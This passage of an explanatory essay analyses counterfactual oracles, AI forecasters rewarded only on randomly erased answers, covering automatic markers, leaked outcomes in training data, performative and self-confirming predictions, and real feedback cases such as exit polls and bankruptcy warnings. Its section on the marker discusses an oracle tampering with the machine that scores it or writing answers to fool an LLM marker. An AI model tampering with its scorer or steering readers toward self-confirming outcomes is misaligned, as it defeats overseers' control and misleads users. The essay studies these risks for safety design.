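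Real errors are probably less random than this, which is worse because an oracle can learn their pattern. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents couldn't properly query the database that holds the list. They found no report of the additions and got the question wrong, because the lack of a report about something so obscure proves little. An oracle trained on such marks would learn to predict what the marker finds, and the marker usually finds nothing about obscure events.

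Most of the other failures came from the named source. Of the three questions the expert annulled, one relied on US government data that a shutdown interrupted, and the other two named sources that never published the figure. Another question asked what a government web page would list during a certain period. One model checked the January version of the page, while a stronger one sometimes found copies archived during that period. Users can avoid much of this by choosing sources that publish on a fixed schedule and by saving the page on the relevant day.

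### Training on resolved questions, and outcomes that leak

Training a forecaster on automatically resolved questions works, at least with questions from the past. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 100,000 true-or-false questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and its best system forecast better than much larger models of the time. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used about 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and let the model search for its own evidence. The model's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, improved by 30–40%. The paper also ranks the model ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but their scores on 265 questions, 0.254 and 0.256, are too close for the difference to mean much.

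Chandak and colleagues made the largest of these sets with a published account of what they discarded. One language model wrote nearly 745,000 candidate questions from 248,321 news articles. Another rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. After further filtering, including a limit of one question per article, 52,183 remained. As a check, they gave a model the source articles, and it answered 95% of the questions correctly, so perhaps one label in twenty is doubtful.

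An oracle that learned only from erasures, at an erasure rate of 1%, would need more than five million questions to collect that many labels. Past questions take far less effort to use, but they can leak, which lets the model find the outcome without predicting it.

A question's wording can reveal its answer. Before Chandak and colleagues cleaned up the questions they had selected, over 40% contained the answer itself. A model trained on questions with such leaks became worse at forecasting.

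Search engines can also leak later information, even when users restrict results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, presumably because the ranking reflected what people have since wanted to know about Wuhan. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched only a frozen news archive, limited to articles published at least a month before the outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026) applied the same 30-day margin to questions about events up to February 2026.

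The choice of question can also hint at the answer. People who write questions from old news tend to ask about things that happened, and in more detail than anyone would have thought of beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They found that even weak classifiers could answer the yes-or-no questions in the same set with over 80% accuracy.

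Finally, the model may have memorized the answer. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but Paleka and colleagues regard it as a guideline and treat only the release date as a strict limit. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used central-bank statements to compare modern language models with readers that couldn't have known the outcomes, and found that the models had memorized some of the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that cleaning the questions doesn't remove such memories, because they are stored in the model itself.

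Erased answers to live questions avoid these problems because the outcomes don't exist yet when the oracle writes. Erasures provide few labels, but those labels are cleaner than the ones from any set of past questions. It is probably most practical to train the oracle on past questions and judge it only by its scores on erased answers.

Live questions don't remove another problem that Paleka and colleagues describe, which arises when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. Under the quadratic score, an oracle that answers 50% each time scores 0.5 per question. An oracle that gives one candidate a 100% chance scores 1 per question if that candidate wins and −1 if not, an average of zero. The honest oracle does better on average, but the overconfident one has the higher score half the time.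 Operators who train several oracles and keep the one with the best score may well keep an overconfident one.

### Answers in words

Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a reward for questions with many possible outcomes. The oracle names the outcome x that it considers most likely and the probability o that x will happen, and the reward is

R = I_E · S_g(I_x, o)

where I_x is 1 if x happens and 0 if it doesn't. The function g must now be increasing as well as convex. If the oracle really gives x the probability p, its best report is o = p, and when the marker scores the answer it can expect g(p) points. Since g is increasing, it does best to name the likeliest outcome.

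With g(o) = o², a right answer earns 2o − o² and a wrong one loses o². Chandak and colleagues used this score to train their forecaster on questions with short written answers. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 points on average, and not guessing earns zero. They then added one point for every correct answer, which amounts to choosing g(o) = o² + o. Reporting the honest probability still gives the highest expected score, but the same guess now earns 0.0525 points on average. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

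The marker still has to decide whether the named outcome is the one that happened. A separate study, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and others, 2025), tested how well language models do this. It measured their agreement with correct marking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On mathematics questions, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the correct answer to compare with. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the correct answer and 0.72 without it. On science and general-knowledge questions, over 80% of the mistakes that frontier models made without the correct answer were wrong answers marked as correct.

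These results suit a counterfactual oracle because its marker always has a recorded outcome to compare with. However, they hold only for questions with a single correct answer, and the researchers had to discard more than half of their material because the questions were too vague or had several answers. The researchers didn't test whether a model could write answers designed to get past the marker.

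Longer answers are much harder to mark. Chandak and colleagues left long forecasts out of their training set because it is unclear how to grade them. Entrants in Armstrong's contest still wanted the oracle to predict whole articles and forum posts, and a trained model to score how similar the predictions were to the real ones.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *PreScience*. They gave language models the earlier papers that a real AI paper had built on and asked for that paper's title and abstract. Another language model scored each attempt from 1, for a related but clearly different paper, to 10, for a paraphrase of the real abstract. Its rankings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Both figures were between 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-L, an older measure based on shared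 wording, reached only 0.27 agreement with the experts.

GPT-5's predictions scored 5.64 on average, while the unaltered abstract of one of the earlier papers, which predicts nothing, averaged 4.31. The scores also varied with the judge. On a sample of 1,000 papers, GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 0.92 points when GPT-5 was the judge, but by only 0.12 when Claude Opus 4.5 was. An oracle trained on such scores would have only a weak incentive to predict better, and the strength of that incentive would depend on which model did the marking.

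Similarity scores can also reward a vague answer over an exact prediction, however good the judge is. Suppose the next paper in some field will be one of three, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. An exact prediction scores 10 if that paper appears and 2 if another does, while a vague blend of all three always scores 6. The best exact prediction averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points, so the oracle scores higher by writing the blend, even though it matches none of the three papers. If the marker checks only whether the prediction matches the published paper, the blend scores nothing, and the oracle's best strategy is to name the most likely paper and give it a probability of 40%.

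*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a yes-or-no standard. A model lists five ideas for a topic, each naming a problem and an approach, and an idea counts as realized if a later paper fits it under fixed criteria. The researchers note that this measures whether somebody pursued the idea, not its scientific value. Important results can also be hard to mark. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) kept only results with at least one measurable outcome, and even some high-impact papers failed that filter.

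### Questions that fail

Armstrong and O'Rourke give "Will this medical treatment work?" as an example of a difficult question. Even once somebody defines "work", the answer can't be marked if nobody tries the treatment, because there is no outcome to record. The oracle therefore has a reason to answer truthfully only if the users commit to testing the treatment after an erasure and actually do so.

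"What is the best plan?" is even less suited to marking without a human reader. The users can't specify the right answer in advance, and no source records it. Even if they carry out the oracle's plan, they see only how that plan went, not how the others would have gone. A panel could judge the plan itself, but it would then be reading the oracle's answer and deciding the oracle's reward, which restores the incentive to persuade. Users can still have people judge a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, because choosing from a short list leaves it little room for persuasion.

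| | Reading can't change the correct answer | Reading can change the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can mark it** | A formal proof; a program run on old data; the number of Atlantic storms this season | A share price; a company's profit; whether two governments sign a treaty |
| **No program can mark it** | Whether an untried treatment works; why an ancient city fell, if no record settles it | What the best plan is; how a company should respond to a rival |

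Erasure is mainly useful for questions in the upper right of the table. It is mostly unnecessary for those in the upper left, such as proofs and storm counts. The marker can check a proof before anyone reads it, but the season's storm count isn't known until months after people have read the forecast. Readers can't change the weather, but in principle they could change the record of it, so erasure still gives some protection for storm forecasts. Bosse and colleagues' agents classed 84 of their 1,499 questions as hurricanes and extreme weather. Nearly all the others concerned people, companies and governments, who can react to a forecast.

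Erasure doesn't help with the questions in the lower row. Those on the left lack only a record, which a trial or a new excavation might supply. Those on the right also need rewording, for example as questions about what will happen if the users adopt one particular plan.

### The dispute over the marker

Turner objects that the marker is a physical machine, which the oracle might influence. This objection applies even to questions that pass the other tests.

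In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai first asked how large the risk of tampering was. It seemed to him a lot smaller with such a simple marker than under reinforcement learning, or than if people determined the outcome after reading the answer. Another commenter said that gradient descent wouldn't favour tampering anyway, and that the real question was what aims training would give the system.

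Dai worked through that suggestion and became less confident. Training might produce a system that tries to reduce the true distance between its answer and the outcome, or one that tries to reduce the distance the marker reports. The two behave identically in every episode without tampering, so they get the same scores, and developers would have to examine how they work inside to distinguish them. Dai then saw that even a system trying to reduce the true distance could do so by changing the outcome, so he asked for a system that acts as if it had no influence. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and left open whether training could produce one.

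With today's systems, the more important question is how much of the oracle's answer the marker has to interpret. Bosse and colleagues' agents see the question and the web but never the forecast, so the forecast can't influence the mistakes they make. The forecast is a number and can be scored by arithmetic. The matching program that Chandak and colleagues used reads an answer of a few words, and the judge in Ajith and colleagues' test reads a whole abstract. A language model that reads the answer is also a reader, and erasure was meant to stop the reward from depending on readers. The agreement rates measured so far come from answers that nobody had optimized against the marker, so they probably overstate how reliable the marker would be with an oracle trained for a long time on its marks.

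Operators can check the recorded outcomes by hand without seeing the oracle's answers, as Bosse and colleagues' expert did for 100 questions. To check how the answers were compared with the outcomes, they would have to read the answers too, and a critic in another early discussion complained that nobody could detect tampering in a design that forbids people to look. An oracle that cares only about the episode would gain nothing from having an erased answer read after the reward is final, though in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design nobody reads it at all. Such an audit is safe only if the oracle is indifferent to what happens after the episode, which is the property that training is least certain to produce.

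## The world where nobody read the answer and the world where someone acts on it

Even with a perfect marker and plenty of labels, a counterfactual oracle predicts what happens when its answer is erased and nobody reads it. Reading the answer can change what happens. For example, managers who learn that the oracle predicts their company will earn 6 million dollars may change their plans, and so may their bank.

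### The two parts of the gap

As before, F is the quantity that people ask about, o is the answer and E is the erasure. The oracle scores best by reporting E(F|E), the expected outcome when nobody reads o. The gap is the amount by which the expected outcome moves once people do read it:

gap(o) = E(F | people read o) − E(F|E)

Users can control some of this gap much better than the rest. To separate the parts, imagine a halfway case in which the answer becomes known but the people who asked for it keep to the plans they already had. The gap is then the sum of two effects:

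effect of the answer being known = E(F | o known, plans kept) − E(F|E)

effect of acting on it = E(F | o known, plans changed) − E(F | o known, plans kept)

Suppose the company would have earned 6 million dollars if nobody had read the forecast. Word of the forecast gets out, suppliers offer easier credit, and the profit rises to 6.5 million. The forecast also encourages the managers to open new branches, whose costs reduce the profit to 5.3 million. The gap is −0.7 million, the sum of +0.5 million from easier credit and −1.2 million from the branches. If the branches had cost only half a million, the gap would have been zero, and the forecast would have looked perfect even though both effects had occurred.

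The managers can remove the second effect by fixing their plans before they read the answer. The first effect works through other people, so the managers can remove it only by keeping the answer secret. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, finds the loop strongest in finance, because the people who watch the signal there also largely determine the outcome.

Users often want a prediction to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates this wish from the need for accuracy, and gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it.

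### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built their small experiment to show the first effect in isolation. Investors and consumers see the forecast and react, and nobody else takes any decision. Company number i earns 26 − i when nobody reads the forecast, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. When people do read it, the profit follows the formula

read profit = 0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

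Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a company that earns a profit of 6 if nobody reads the oracle's forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6 and the forecast is published, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. For a published forecast x to come true, it must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. The table shows four possible forecasts for this company.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Error if erased | Error if read |
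|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The network learned only from erased episodes, so training drove it towards the third row. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its mean squared error during training. The error went to zero in erased episodes but not in read episodes.

Some arithmetic shows where the second curve should settle. A fully trained network forecasts each company's unread profit u. The company then earns 1.3u, and the forecast misses by 0.3u. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error is

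0.09 × (0² + 1² + … + 25²) / 26 = 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1

This is consistent with a curve that stays above zero, and it corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4 on profits that range up to 32.5. More training can't reduce this error because the network already gives the answer that maximizes its reward.

The oracle's forecasts are too low by the same proportion for every company that makes a profit, so they still rank the companies correctly if all 26 forecasts are published together. Publishing only one forecast can change the ranking. A company that would earn 20 if nobody read its forecast would earn 26 after the forecast was published, overtaking the leader, which earns 25 without a published forecast.

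The experiment shows that an oracle can learn its task perfectly and still be wrong in almost every case its users see. It doesn't show how large the gap would be in practice, because Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the reaction formula themselves.

### Forecasts that stay right after publication

A user who knew the formula could not correct the oracle's forecasts by multiplying them by 1.3, because investors respond to the figure they see. Publishing 7.8 instead of 6 would raise the profit to 8.88, publishing 8.88 would raise it to 9.53, and publishing 9.53 would raise it to 9.92. The corrections shrink each time, and the series approaches 10.5.

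Companies that use predictive models do much the same when they retrain a model on the latest data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that this influence can make a prediction inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

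Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a rule D(θ), which gives the data that arise when people use a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. Erasure makes D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using model θ, the same for every θ, so both definitions reduce to the ordinary goal of minimizing risk on a fixed distribution.

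Otherwise the stable and optimal forecasts can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Let the forecast chance of heads be 0.5 + θ and the real chance be 0.5 + μ + aθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and a is the strength of the forecast's influence. If error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − a) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2a). The table uses μ = 0.1 and a = 0.2.

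| Forecast | Published chance of heads | Real chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a counterfactual oracle would give | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The forecast with the smallest average error is also the furthest from the chance it brings about, because a forecast that exaggerates the coin's bias makes the coin easier to predict. The counterfactual oracle is off by two points, but not because it tried to influence the coin.

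If retraining converges, it converges to the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does converge when the error function is smooth and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and when a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. For the companies, with squared error, this requires the multiplier on the forecast, 0.6 in the formula, to be less than 1. If investors added 1.2 times the forecast instead, the published figures would be 6, 11.4, 17.9 and so on, growing without limit.

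A stable forecast needn't be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which the usual retraining methods converge on the model with the highest performative risk. A forecast that looks accurate may not be good either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the outcomes even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from what happened.

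Stable forecasts would have a large practical advantage over erasure. People see the outcome in every read episode, so an oracle trained on read outcomes would get about 99 labels for each one it gets at an erasure rate of 1%. Whether this is worth the loss of erasure depends mostly on how strongly people react to the forecast. If raising the forecast by one unit always moves the outcome by less than one unit, only one forecast can be self-confirming, so the oracle can't choose between futures. The bank run described earlier breaks this condition, with self-confirming forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, and there the erasure design seems clearly better.

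Even a single self-confirming forecast may not be what the user wants. For an investor who asks what the company would earn on its own merits, a forecast of 6 is more useful than one of 10.5, which comes true only because the oracle published it.

Some questions survive publication without an accurate number. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a condition for this, meant for the low-bandwidth oracle. Let L be the list of allowed answers, including a blank answer ∅, and let R(o′) be the reward for answer o′. The question is "top answer preserving" if

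argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where argmax picks the answer in L with the highest expected reward. In other words, the best answer when the oracle stays silent must remain the best answer when it speaks.

For example, suppose the oracle has to name the share that will rise most next week, and three shares would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if it gave the blank answer. If being named adds one percentage point to a share's rise, the first share is still the only right answer, because naming the second lifts it only to 4%. If being named adds three points, the second share rises by 6% when the oracle names it and beats the first. Naming either of these two shares then earns the full reward, and the oracle's choice decides which one wins. The condition holds as long as the top share's lead over the second is larger than the boost from being named.

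### How Christiano and Trazzi can both be right

Christiano's guarantee is that randomly chosen checks are representative of all the answers. Trazzi objected that once people read the oracle's predictions, the world is no longer the one it trained on, and the predictions can become arbitrarily wrong.

The two claims concern different kinds of error. The guarantee, P(B|E) = P(B|not E), requires that B depend only on the question and the answer. In the company experiment, if a bad forecast is one that differs by more than 1 from the profit when nobody reads it, a trained network gives no bad forecasts in either kind of episode, as Christiano's argument implies. If a bad forecast is instead one that differs by more than 1 from the profit that actually follows, none of the 26 forecasts is bad in an erased episode, but 22 are bad when people read them. The network gives the same forecasts in both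 cases, but the profit changes when people read them.

Trazzi's word "arbitrarily" is fair in that training puts no limit on the gap, since none of the oracle's labels come from the world where someone reads its answer. He added that the size of the error would depend on how manipulative the predictions were and how many people saw them. Another participant hoped the error would stay small because the oracle doesn't search for self-confirming predictions.

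Armstrong's example of a perverse donor supports that hope. If nobody reads the prediction, the donor hands over the original cheque for £1,000,000, so a counterfactual oracle predicts that sum. The donor reads this and gives £999,999. The prediction is wrong by one pound, whereas the only self-confirming prediction is £0. But a truthful prediction can also cause a large change by accident. Announcing a 30% chance of a bank run might be enough to start one. Whether the outcome stays close to the prediction depends on how people react, which the oracle's design doesn't control.

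### Estimating the gap

Operators can measure the average gap without using up any erasures. In each read episode they have both the forecast and the outcome. If the erased episodes show that the oracle forecasts the unread world well, the average difference between forecast and outcome is the gap. For the 26 companies, a few read episodes each would reveal the extra 30%. The operators must keep these differences out of the oracle's training, along with everything else that follows from a read answer.

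Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests using the oracle itself to estimate how far a prediction might manipulate its readers. He considers a system without any reward that predicts the next observation in a series. In an erased episode, a special erasure signal enters the series before the next observation. Operators can ask for the most likely observation with or without that signal. With the signal, the prediction describes the unread world, and Armstrong stresses that its meaning is easy to grasp because it contains no loop. Without the signal, the system looks for a self-confirming prediction. He proposes comparing the two predictions to get the estimate.

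For the company with an unread profit of 6, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5, which differ by 4.5, but publishing the prediction of 6 would change the profit by only 1.8. Armstrong's comparison is therefore better for warning that a prediction could affect the outcome than for measuring the effect. It also requires operators to run the self-confirming predictor that erasure was meant to avoid, and when several predictions confirm themselves, the difference depends on which one the system finds.

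A safer question names the published figure, as in "What will the profit be if we publish a forecast of 6?" It has one answer, 7.8. A counterfactual oracle couldn't learn to answer such questions from its own labels, because no erased episode contains a published 6. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to predict what would happen if it released a given answer. The system would learn from a fixed body of data, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it were too high. The paper makes a formal argument and gives requirements for preparing the data, but no finished algorithm.

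### How far published forecasts have moved real outcomes

French elections provide a clean measurement of how a forecast affects voting, in circumstances that resemble an erasure. Some of France's overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had already made the result public. A reform ended this, so researchers could compare voting with and without the forecast. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper also reports that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

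An oracle's turnout forecast for those territories, based on the world where nobody read it, would thus have been about 11 points too high if the oracle's users had also published the expected result. Few questions allow such a comparison. According to *Price as Focal Point*, donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to polls, debates and prediction markets at the same time, and isolating the effect of one forecast takes a natural experiment or methods that researchers don't yet have. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because voters may stay at home if their side seems sure to win, or the losing side may mobilize.

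The bankruptcy forecast that illustrates the problem of oracles has a real counterpart. An auditor who doubts that a company can survive the next year issues a "going concern" opinion, which American public companies must disclose. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) covers 20,773 yearly records of American companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors had issued a warning in 1,535 of them, and 282 of those (18%) were followed by a bankruptcy filing within a year, compared with 240 (1.2%) of the other 19,238.

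Most of that difference might reflect good auditing, since auditors see confidential documents that researchers don't. Papakostas and colleagues therefore calculated the warning's own effect under different assumptions about how much auditors privately know. A warning adds 10 percentage points to the average company's chance of bankruptcy if private information matters very little, 4.1 points if it matters moderately, and 0.7 points if it matters a lot. One skewed assumption gives 0.3 points. The video-rental chain Blockbuster received a warning in 2009. Under one assumption, its chance of bankruptcy was 2.9% without the warning and 10.7% with it, and under another, 4.0% and 6.3%.

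Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings probably do cause some bankruptcies. But their method assumes that a warning never prevents one, so it can't produce a negative estimate, even though a warning might well push managers to raise money in time. The study is better evidence that the gap is hard to measure from ordinary records than it is of the gap's exact size.

House prices are a third case. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. Zillow sometimes changes its algorithm, which moves the estimates even though the homes are the same. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* uses these updates to show that listing and selling prices respond to the Zestimate, and that Zillow soon revises its estimates in response to those prices. Yu's *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* found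 the same influence on selling prices in 120,482 sales around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019. Buyers and sellers relied on the estimate more when their private information made it harder to agree. The estimate affects prices because both sides know it and can use it as a common reference point.

The loop doesn't seem to amplify errors, though in principle a wrong estimate could produce wrong prices and then worse estimates. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* reports that each effect along the way was sizable but less than one, and that the disturbance following the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 faded within a few months. The 0.6 in the formula for the 26 companies is also less than one. This suggests that publishing estimates doesn't normally cause runaway loops, at least for houses. Markets in which people can trade within seconds may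 react more strongly.

### Erased days are not ordinary days

The gap is the difference between the read world and the unread world, but the unread world may itself be unusual. As noted earlier, people might react wildly to a very rare erasure. They may also have come to depend on the oracle. A retailer that has ordered its stock from the oracle's forecasts for five years may have dismissed its own forecasters. When an erasure happens, the retailer has to order without guidance, so the oracle's sales forecast describes a week of empty shelves and unsold goods. People who read the forecast on a normal day would take those disrupted sales as a baseline.

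The retailer could keep a backup forecaster for days when the oracle's answer is erased. Those days would then be more ordinary, but the oracle would have to predict how the retailer reacts to the backup's forecast.

The difficulty is greater when the backup is another oracle, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to put an erased question to a second oracle. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second answers. Users want to know E(F|E₁,E₂), the outcome when nobody reads either answer, but the first oracle is rewarded for reporting E(F|E₁), which includes the second oracle's influence.

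The company with an unread profit of 6 shows the size of the problem at an erasure rate of 1%. If users turn to a second oracle after an erasure and stop there, the second oracle predicts what happens when both answers stay hidden and forecasts 6. The first knows that people will read that 6 in 99 cases out of 100 and forecasts

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78

With a third oracle in reserve, the first one's forecast rises to about 8.86. Each additional oracle adds roughly one more round of the corrections described above, and if users never stop asking, the first forecast reaches 10.5, the self-confirming one. A single extra oracle therefore does limited harm here. The danger is that users will keep asking indefinitely, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* predicts that users who want every answer will do so, perhaps rewording the question. The answers to related questions can also reveal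 what the erased answer said.

Rival oracles, like the two banks' oracles in the earlier example, do more damage than a backup because nobody has to break a rule for it to happen. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the only pair of forecasts that neither oracle would change is a self-confirming one.

Two rival oracles forecasting the profit of the same company come very close to this. Suppose that investors react to whichever forecast is public, or to the average if there are two, and that each oracle has its own 1% draw. If both give the same forecast x, then

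x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

which gives x ≈ 10.39. When people read both forecasts, the company earns 10.43, so the gap has almost vanished. But it has vanished because the two oracles together behave like an ordinary one that predicts the read world. That does little harm with this company, which has only one self-confirming profit. In the case of the bank run, the two oracles could settle on any of the self-confirming forecasts, including the one that ruins the bank. If both used a single shared draw, each would go back to forecasting 6.

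### Hiding the erasure until the episode ends

An entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed a way to stop people from noticing an erasure while it could still affect their behaviour. The oracle chooses a message from a list and a delivery time t. A machine delivers the message then, unless an erasure has occurred. The users learn about the erasure only at the end of the episode, when they enter the message they wish they had received and the time t* when they wish it had arrived. If the oracle's message matches theirs, the oracle scores −(t* − t)². If the messages differ, the penalty is unlimited.

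One of the entrant's examples uses a second oracle to deal with the gap itself. An investor buys shares based on three months of price forecasts from a counterfactual oracle. The purchases gradually move the market, so the later forecasts become less and less reliable. The second oracle has to send an alert when the forecasts are no longer worth using. Suppose it chooses day 40. Normally the alert arrives on day 40 and the investor discards the remaining forecasts. After an erasure no alert arrives, and on day 90 the investor looks back, decides that the forecasts went wrong on day 43 and enters that date, which gives the second oracle a score of −9.

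Until day 40 the investor can't tell an erased episode from a normal one, so they behave the same way in both. The oracle's prediction about those 40 days therefore holds equally in the world where someone reads the answer. The two worlds diverge only when the alert is due. In the erased world, the investor has to keep trading on stale forecasts for another 50 days to produce the label.

The entrant's scheme depends on the investor's judgement, but the oracle can't sway that judgement because the investor makes it without seeing the oracle's answer. The scheme also needs a question whose answer can wait, because an investor who expects a forecast this morning will notice if none arrives.

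## Forecasts, warnings and choices between options

The difference between what happens when people read the oracle's answer and what happens when they don't matters more for some uses than others, depending on what people do with the answer. Someone who buys fifty shares after reading a price forecast barely changes the price. A town that reads a flood forecast and builds a barrier hopes to prevent the flooding that the oracle forecast. A foundation choosing between research projects wants to know how each would turn out if funded, and the oracle can't learn that unless the foundation sometimes funds projects without the oracle's advice.

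### Forecasts

A sample entry under *Contest* is a request for Google's share price a month ahead, scored by squared error. The answer would predict what the market will pay in a month if nobody sees the forecast. According to the entry, it would show Google's true value, but if Google is overpriced and stays overpriced for the month, the forecast will exceed that value by the same amount.

A small investor can still use such a forecast. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and the oracle forecasts 104. Someone who buys fifty shares can expect to earn about 200 dollars, because so small a purchase doesn't move the price. A large fund's own buying reduces its profit, even if the forecast is correct. If the fund pushes the price up to 103 while buying, it pays about 101.50 dollars a share on average and earns only about 2.50 a share when the price reaches 104.

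How much the reader's influence matters also depends on how uncertain the forecast already was. If the price in a month typically misses the best possible forecast by 8 dollars, and the reader's own trades shift it by 1 dollar, the typical miss grows to √(8² + 1²), or about 8.06 dollars, which is too small a change to notice. In another sample entry, for the low-bandwidth oracle, the programmer invests discreetly in the company that the oracle picks. Discretion also helps a counterfactual oracle's reader, since it keeps other people from reacting.

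One hope in the sample entry was that such forecasts would eventually remove noise from the stock market. People would have to publish the forecasts for that to happen, and other traders would react to each one. If they believed the forecast of 104, they would bid the price up at once, and nobody could earn the 4 dollars any more.

With a list of tournament questions, such as the Metaculus entry proposed, one erasure might yield 500 labels instead of one. Many of these questions are about outcomes that a single company or ministry can't change much by reading the forecasts, such as a foreign election or another country's growth rate. A company can use the forecasts to decide where to open an office, and a ministry can use them to decide how much grain to store. Posting them on a popular website could influence events, as exit polls changed turnout in France's overseas territories.

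An entrant who had competed in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, warned that the oracle would answer a question exactly as worded. The project had asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters had a lasting peace in mind and gave a low probability, but the countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later. An oracle that foresaw this would give a high probability, which would mislead anyone who read it as a forecast of peace. The entrant also proposed that people look at the erased probabilities after the events and calculate the score. That would let people read the answer before the reward is set, so a program should calculate the score instead.

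One entry judges how far to trust a forecast by having a second counterfactual oracle predict the first one's score. Users discard the first answer if the predicted score is too low. For the Google share, the second oracle might predict an average squared error of 64, which corresponds to the 8 dollars above. The same random draw has to decide whether both answers are erased, because the first oracle gets a score only when its answer is erased.

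### Warnings

The reader of a warning wants to know what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of a flood next spring that would cost 10 million dollars. A barrier costs 1 million dollars and cuts the chance by nine tenths, to 3%. The town should build it if the chance of a flood without it is above about 11%, because the barrier then saves more on average than it costs.

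The table compares three forecasts under the quadratic score, assuming that the town follows this rule whenever it reads the forecast.

| Forecast | Does the town build? | Chance of a flood after reading | Average score, marked after reading | Average score, marked after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | 30% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 12% | Yes | 3% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 30% | Yes | 3% | 0.80 | 0.58 |

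No forecast in this example stays accurate once the town has read it. A forecast of 30% leads the town to build the barrier, which makes the flood unlikely, and a forecast of 3% leads it to do nothing, which leaves the chance at 30%. An oracle scored on what happens after its forecast is read does best by giving a figure just high enough to get the barrier built. That figure is neither the risk without the barrier nor the risk with it, and it would mislead a town considering a more expensive barrier. A barrier costing 2 million is worth building at a 30% risk, where it saves 2.7 million on average, but not at 12%, where it saves about 1.1 million.

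The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 30%. If the town builds the barrier and stays dry, this doesn't count against the oracle, because its reward was zero once the town read the answer. The 30% includes the effect of everything else that might protect the town, such as warnings from the ordinary weather service, because those would exist even if nobody read the answer.

Erasing a warning causes a loss that erasing a share forecast doesn't. The town loses 3 million dollars on average without the barrier and 1.3 million with it, including the cost of building, so the warning is worth 1.7 million. At an erasure rate of 1%, the average loss from erasure is 17,000 dollars per question, but the whole loss falls on the one town in a hundred that gets no warning. Where lives are at stake, operators may want a much lower rate, and they would then need another source of labels.

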